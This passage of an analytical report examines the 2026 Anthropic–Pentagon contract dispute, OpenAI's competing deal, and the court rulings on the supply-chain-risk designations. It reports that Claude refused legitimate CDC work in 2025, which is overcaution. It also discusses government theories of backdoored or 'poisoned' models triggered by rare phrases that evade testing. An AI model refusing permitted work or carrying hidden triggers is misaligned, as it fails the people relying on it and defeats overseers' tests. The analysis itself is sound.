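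Michael replied on X that he wanted "to end all speculation" and that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. This could be true only if the talks had ended since the previous morning. Judge Lin dates no email in the case later than 4 March.

Anthropic sued four days later. Within hours, Michael said in an interview that the lawsuit was an "expected reaction" and would not change the Pentagon's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal*, 2026).

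Some people on both sides still hoped to restart the talks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that the investor Brad Gerstner, who advises Amodei, could act as a go-between, and that Anthropic might donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. Neither idea had much to do with weapons or surveillance, which suggests that personal and political hostility had by then become a separate obstacle.

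The memo continued to hurt Anthropic in court. Michael cited it in his declaration of 17 March. At a hearing on 30 July, a government lawyer argued that an internal message hostile to the Department's leaders was evidence of the company's intent, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The lawyer was probably referring to the same memo.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

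OpenAI agreed to the "any lawful use" wording that Anthropic had refused. Nolan reports that OpenAI said the deal also made explicit that domestic surveillance is unlawful under existing US law. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid some surveillance that the law allows.

The difference matters most for data bought in bulk. As OpenAI described its wording, the Department could analyze such data whenever its lawyers considered that lawful. Critics pointed this out as soon as OpenAI announced the deal, and added that intelligence agencies may also process data on Americans that they collect "incidentally" while targeting foreigners. To match Anthropic's limit on weapons, OpenAI would have needed a separate clause.

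Amodei's phrase "safety theater" referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on, presumably technical checks on what users ask the model to do. He had a reasonable point, because a filter usually can't determine from a request to identify 500 phones whether a judge approved the search or whether the owners are Americans. It also can't determine whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. But Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. If OpenAI's checks could block at least the most obvious misuse, they offered protection that Anthropic did not have on Claude Gov.

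OpenAI argued in its defense that the law already ruled out the surveillance people feared. Altman also made a political argument on 5 March, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Michael had been making much the same argument against Anthropic for months.

OpenAI acknowledged to its critics that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated it to add restrictions on intelligence agencies' use of its models. Amodei could take this as support for his view that the original terms were weak. The renegotiation also shows that the Department was willing to tighten surveillance language within a week of the first deal for a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use". That makes it more believable that Michael was ready to do something similar for Anthropic.

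Michael told All-In that Altman had tried to protect Anthropic by urging him not to designate the company and offering to look for terms that Anthropic could accept too. Michael had an obvious interest in praising a new supplier, but if he was right, Amodei had attacked someone who was arguing on Anthropic's behalf.

Michael's draft of 4 March may have resembled OpenAI's contract, because he wanted the same terms for every supplier. Axios doubted that OpenAI's exact language would satisfy Anthropic and called this a "perhaps insurmountable obstacle".

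### What Michael may have meant

The simplest explanation is that the email was accurate and the two sides differed by a few words. Parloff's description of the requested change supports this, and many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei told Axios that a deal had been "within inches". But the two sides had also differed by a phrase on 27 February, by Amodei's account, and they failed to agree then. Michael may have been right that only a few words were in dispute but too hopeful about what Amodei would accept.

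Michael may also have been open to a deal that Hegseth would have rejected. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to any lawful use. A contract that kept both redlines would not have met that condition, whatever its wording. But Michael had to keep the Department's AI running. He told All-In that the main reason for talking to Anthropic was that Claude was "deeply embedded", and that he would now have to disentangle it. Axios reported that the military was using Claude extensively in the Iran war, and that insiders thought rival models might need months to come close to it.

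Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, so he can't have said a deal was "very close" because he was unaware of what another office was doing. He may have regarded the assessment as paperwork for a decision that Hegseth had already announced. Or he may have thought a contract would reduce the risk, since he had listed Anthropic's insistence on extra terms as one of its causes. That is harder to believe, because he had also written that Anthropic might tamper with its model during a war, and new contract language would do little about that.

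The Department may also have been using the designation as leverage. Hegseth had used the threat of it that way on 24 February. A signed designation could have served the same purpose, because the Department could offer to withdraw it in return for a contract. Michael's remark about running out of time would fit a final push before the letter arrived.

By 4 March, there is less evidence that the designation was a bargaining tool. In the sentences Judge Lin quotes, Michael does not mention the designation or offer to lift it. Hegseth had called his decision final, and a deal would have been worth much less to Anthropic while Trump's order to the other agencies stood. Judge Lin thought it plausible that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after publicly punishing Anthropic. If so, the talks were sincere and the designation was not a bargaining tool.

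The second explanation seems most likely because it fits both Hegseth's public position and Michael's need for the software, and is compatible with a small difference in wording.

Michael's own accounts do little to settle the question. On 5 March he told Pirate Wires that autonomous weapons and surveillance were "red herrings". That evening on All-In, a host asked why the Department had not simply dropped Anthropic. Michael said he did not see the designation as punitive. He said he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model whose makers' policy preferences might affect its answers, though Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. If he believed that, it is hard to see why he had been trying the day before to keep the same model in the Department, unless he wanted it only until he had a replacement.

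Michael told the story differently on the Ruthless podcast, in a passage that CDR Salamander published after Judge Lin's August ruling. He said Anthropic pulled out on Thursday, 26 February, before Hegseth's deadline, while calling Trump a dictator and comparing Altman to Hitler. He seems to have mixed up Amodei's public refusal, which contained no such insults, with an exaggerated version of the memo that leaked six days later. He did not mention the 4 March email there, in which he thanked Amodei for a new draft. He would have had no new draft to thank him for if Anthropic had pulled out on 26 February.

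## Did the negotiation justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

The negotiation gave the Department a good reason to stop buying Claude, but very little reason to think Anthropic would sabotage it. The courts split on whether the two designations were legal. Judge Rita Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026, and a month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Section 4713 designation. Much of the split comes from the statutes, because only Section 3252 requires an "adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted and whether he should have heard from Anthropic first.

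Almost all of the Department's reasoning is in Michael's memo, which he finished one working day after Hegseth announced the result. The file also contains a due diligence report that an outside vendor prepared on 26 February, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

In the memo, Michael blamed Anthropic for four things it had done during the talks. He also warned that the company could alter or disable Claude during a war.

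### Terms stricter than the law

The emails confirm Michael's first complaint, that Anthropic had insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Amodei was open about wanting two limits the law did not impose, and he defended them from December to March.

Michael then wrote that Anthropic was using these terms to give itself "an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. But a veto is the power to stop something from happening, and Anthropic could at most have complained afterwards of a breach of contract.

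The Department had also used Claude under the same two limits for about two years. Judge Lin found no sign in its files that anyone had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael could answer that the limits mattered more once the military depended on Claude, and that Hegseth had changed the policy in January. Those are reasons to replace a supplier whose terms no longer suit the Department, but they don't make the supplier more likely to tamper with its product.

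### The "approval role"

The memo's second charge was that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later based this charge on the disputed 4 December remark about calling Anthropic for an exception to a redline.

Even if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, he was describing an offer to relax a rule. A contract that allows exceptions by telephone gives the supplier some decisions to make during an operation, but it is still more permissive than a complete ban. The emails suggest that Anthropic did not want a broader say over operations, since Amodei wrote in January that he was not second-guessing how the Department ran them.

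### Hostility in the press

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and listed public statements by Amodei and others as grounds for distrust. Anthropic did argue its case in public. But that is almost worthless as evidence of a plan to sabotage Claude, because a supplier that meant to corrupt its model in secret would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

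In court, the government tried to show that its distrust of Anthropic had begun during the private talks. It cited an email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. Judge Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". She found no discussion in the correspondence of Anthropic being untrustworthy.

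### The executive's question

The memo's last complaint about Anthropic's conduct was that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. In a 17 March declaration, Michael explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies operational software to the Department. Press reports in the court file linked the episode to Palantir and the 3 January Maduro raid, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

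This is the most relevant of the four complaints because it concerns a real operation. Michael noted that the existing terms clearly permitted the use. If an executive doubted even a permitted use, the Department could reasonably wonder how Anthropic would read its terms in a harder case. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

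But the Department's file does not show what the executive asked. The executive may have raised a moral or legal objection, or asked whether Claude could do the task. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use, and the government did not dispute that in court. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

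If the question was about the January raid, it probably also came earlier than the memo implies. Michael listed it last, as something that made Anthropic's existing hostility worse. But the raid took place before his hopeful email of 14 January, so he may have negotiated for weeks after the question came up without treating it as a threat.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

Michael's most serious claim was technical. He warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the Department had crossed a redline. He also warned of hidden biases or backdoors, and of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic fed it new data.

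Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. In their account, a new version of Claude reaches the Department in four steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Department or one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud providers and the Department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people.
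3. The Department decides whether to approve it for operations.
4. Once installed, the model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot reach it, change it or switch it off.

A model that never changes after installation cannot drift, and any replacement would go through the same tests.

Michael's position changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would build a hidden flaw into a future version of Claude.

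Officials can make honest mistakes about new technology, and dropping a wrong claim is better than defending it. But sudden interference was the main danger cited in the memo, and the Department had been running Claude Gov for a year, so its own engineers could presumably have told Michael how the model was installed. Anthropic could have told him too, if the Department had shown the company his assessment before acting on it.

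The poisoning theory is harder to dismiss. Testers can try only a sample of the questions that soldiers and analysts will ask, so a model that behaved normally except when a prompt contained some rare phrase might pass every test. But the government did not argue this in detail. It offered no evidence that the Department's tests were inadequate, and it reported no findings from the audit it was conducting of the Anthropic software already on its systems.

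The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any other supplier of a frontier model could hide a flaw just as Anthropic could. The government therefore had to argue that Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to do so, and its evidence was the contract dispute, the press statements and the executive's question.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

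The government's lawyers repeatedly brought up prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Michael cited the incident in both declarations. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness, or was unhappy with the solution.

The incident is very weak evidence of sabotage, but it does show that Anthropic's training choices can leave a government agency with a model that refuses legitimate work. This is a real problem for an agency that discovers it while studying an outbreak, whatever Anthropic intended. The military faced less risk because it used Claude Gov, not the commercial model. The D.C. Circuit later relied on a similar concern about training, and its reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having bad motives.

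### The negotiator as judge

Michael wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while he was still negotiating with the company. Under the Department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have written it. Michael said in a declaration that, after several reorganizations in 2025, his office had taken over supply-chain assessments for AI because of its expertise. Judge Lin noted that he did not claim the intelligence under secretary was unavailable, or that anyone had changed the regulation.

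Michael's explanation has some merit, since few people in the Department knew more about Claude or Anthropic's demands. But he had spent three months failing to get the contract he wanted, and Amodei's public statements had been directed partly at him. An intelligence official with no part in the talks might have asked for proof that Anthropic could switch Claude off, and would have had less reason to treat a public quarrel as a security threat.

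Michael's reported stock in xAI was another possible conflict of interest, because xAI's model might have replaced Claude. An official who owns part of a company should not normally judge whether its competitor is a threat to the country. How serious the conflict was depends on what the stock was worth, whether he still held it during the talks, and whether ethics officials had cleared him to take part. Judge Lin did not rely on his stock ownership. Michael was also still trying to sign Anthropic on 4 March, which fits poorly with a plan to favor xAI.

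### The two statutes

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that foreign attackers could reach military systems through a global supply chain. In its first instructions for using the law, in 2012, the Department described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has broader wording. The government has rarely used it, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

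| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the Department can exclude the supplier from | Purchases for national security systems | Covered purchases generally |
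| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down | Upheld |

Because of the rule on courts, Anthropic had to file two separate cases, and it filed both on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted in February. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the other case.

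The April order did not reverse Judge Lin's ruling, although some news reports said it did. The law firm Jones Walker explained that the government's appeal from her ruling went to a different court, the Ninth Circuit. Both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In April the D.C. Circuit mostly weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges interfering with how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But it also agreed to decide the case quickly.

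### Judge Lin's final ruling

Judge Lin decided the case without a trial because neither side seriously disputed the facts. Anthropic won on three main grounds.

The first was retaliation for speech. Anthropic had to prove that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove it would have done the same without them. Judge Lin found direct evidence in the Department's documents. Michael had named Anthropic's statements to the press as a cause of the rising risk, and Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the paperwork, and she thought this timing made sense only if he wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

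The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract without speaking publicly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the private talks had stayed polite and Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute was in the news. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

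The second ground was due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something important away. The government had called Anthropic a danger to the country and cut it off from federal work without first showing it the evidence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to express concern. Judge Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting before explaining, but the Department had not shown one. Because the Department decided when to install new models, it could have refused the next version of Claude while it considered Anthropic's reply.

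Judge Lin's third ground was that the designation broke the statute and the rules for reasonable decision-making. In her reading, Section 3252 covers hidden attacks, and a company that states its terms openly does not become an adversary by sticking to them. Hegseth also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any alternatives. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this problem in the memo and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to address it.

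She also concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The Department had prepared them in one working day to support a decision that Hegseth had already announced, and it changed them in court. Michael's "very close" email of 4 March supported this conclusion, though she wrote that she would have reached it without the email.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a program to defend computer systems with a new model, Mythos. Ten days later senior White House officials discussed working together on it with Amodei, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use the model. The White House might have disagreed with Hegseth, but the agency's reported use is harder to reconcile with the Section 4713 designation, which was still in force, because the agency belongs to the Department.

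Anthropic lost on some points. Judge Lin rejected its claim that Trump had no constitutional authority to order agencies to stop using Claude, and she excused several agencies because they had taken no final action. Her ruling also left the Department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit split two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. President George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson.

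Katsas started from the words "any person" and "manipulate". In his reading, a supplier poses a risk under Section 4713 if it might shape a product to deny the government some function. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were "noble".

Katsas's reasoning removed the biggest weakness in the Department's case. Judge Lin had asked for a reason to believe that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and the government could not give her one. Katsas did not need one because he considered it enough that Anthropic decides through training what each new Claude will and will not do.

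He dealt with Anthropic's lack of a remote "kill switch" in a similar way. He wrote that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it would always need the next version, which Anthropic would always train. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he had made the same point in May, when he told Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

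Katsas was right that a promise about the installed model offers little assurance about the next one. But the Department tests new models too, and can keep the old one for a while if the new one refuses too much. His argument is more convincing over several years, because a Department that relied on Claude would eventually have to accept whatever Anthropic trained or change suppliers under pressure.

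The majority also worried that Claude is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had told Michael much the same thing in January. The judges counted this unpredictability as a reason to let the Department drop Anthropic, though it applies just as much to whichever model replaces Claude.

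Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the designation, because the Department had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". He also accepted Hegseth's choice of "a clean break" over examining each contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive.

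The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in this case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argued that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. That is a good argument for ending the relationship, but it is less clear why it would also justify calling the company a security risk, particularly when the company had offered to help remove its product.

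### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson agreed with Judge Lin about the lack of evidence. At the May hearing, she said she could see no "maliciousness", despite Michael's "best efforts" in the memo, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

Her dissent was mainly about the word "manipulate". Because Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering similarly deliberate and deceptive acts. On that reading, it does not cover a contractor openly stating and enforcing limits on its product.

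Three things that Anthropic might do show how far apart these readings are. The opinions do not discuss these exact cases, so the answers are estimates:

| What Anthropic does | Section 3252, as Judge Lin reads it | Section 4713, as Katsas reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains the next Claude to fail in combat | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains the next Claude to refuse to choose targets by itself | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
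| Leaves the model alone and bans that use in the contract | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

The middle case is difficult for Katsas's reading because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If doing so openly counts as manipulation, OpenAI, Google and xAI pose the same kind of risk as Anthropic, and the secretary can choose which of them to designate. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

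Katsas's defenders could reply that the secretary must still find a real danger to national security, and that voters and Congress can hold him to account. Those checks offer some protection, but in this case the secretary based his finding on a four-page memo whose central claim the government later dropped.

### Where the judges read the same negotiation differently

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The two rulings are compatible on the main statutory question, because a company that is not an adversary under Section 3252 could still be a person who might manipulate a product under the other statute. But the courts also disagreed about speech and due process, and the difference between the statutes cannot fully explain that disagreement, since the same Constitution applied in both cases.

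Katsas and Judge Lin disagreed first about what had caused the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas, because Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the contract and gave no sign that he would do so if it accepted. Judge Lin argued that accepting would not have helped, since the government had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed. Her argument is a fair criticism of the government's legal position, but it is weaker evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February, because he had been offering a deal and would probably have taken one.

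The later documents support her reading better. Michael could have limited his memo to the refused contract term, but he also counted Anthropic's statements to the press as a separate cause of the danger, and a judge can reasonably take him at his word. Most likely the refusal led to the designation, and the publicity made the government's response harsher.

The courts were also judging different actions. Judge Lin considered the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained insults and banned all business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed that ban, so the ban is hard to see as anything but punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary decision not to buy something. The same evidence of anger therefore counts for more against the posts than against the exclusion.

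The Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials for the Section 4713 designation on 19 March. Anthropic responded, but on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind. On procedure, Katsas concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference, and that the Department could hear from the company after the designation because it needed to act quickly.

Judge Lin had relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August ruling in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company, over its label as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court refused to presume that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. Katsas could point out that Anthropic had since had a chance to respond and had failed to change the decision, but an official who has publicly called his decision final is much less likely to be persuaded than one who is still making up his mind. Anthropic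 could also have quickly corrected some of the memo's claims.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings and Judge Lin's.

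Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

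Until the court acts, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and to defense contractors for nonmilitary work.
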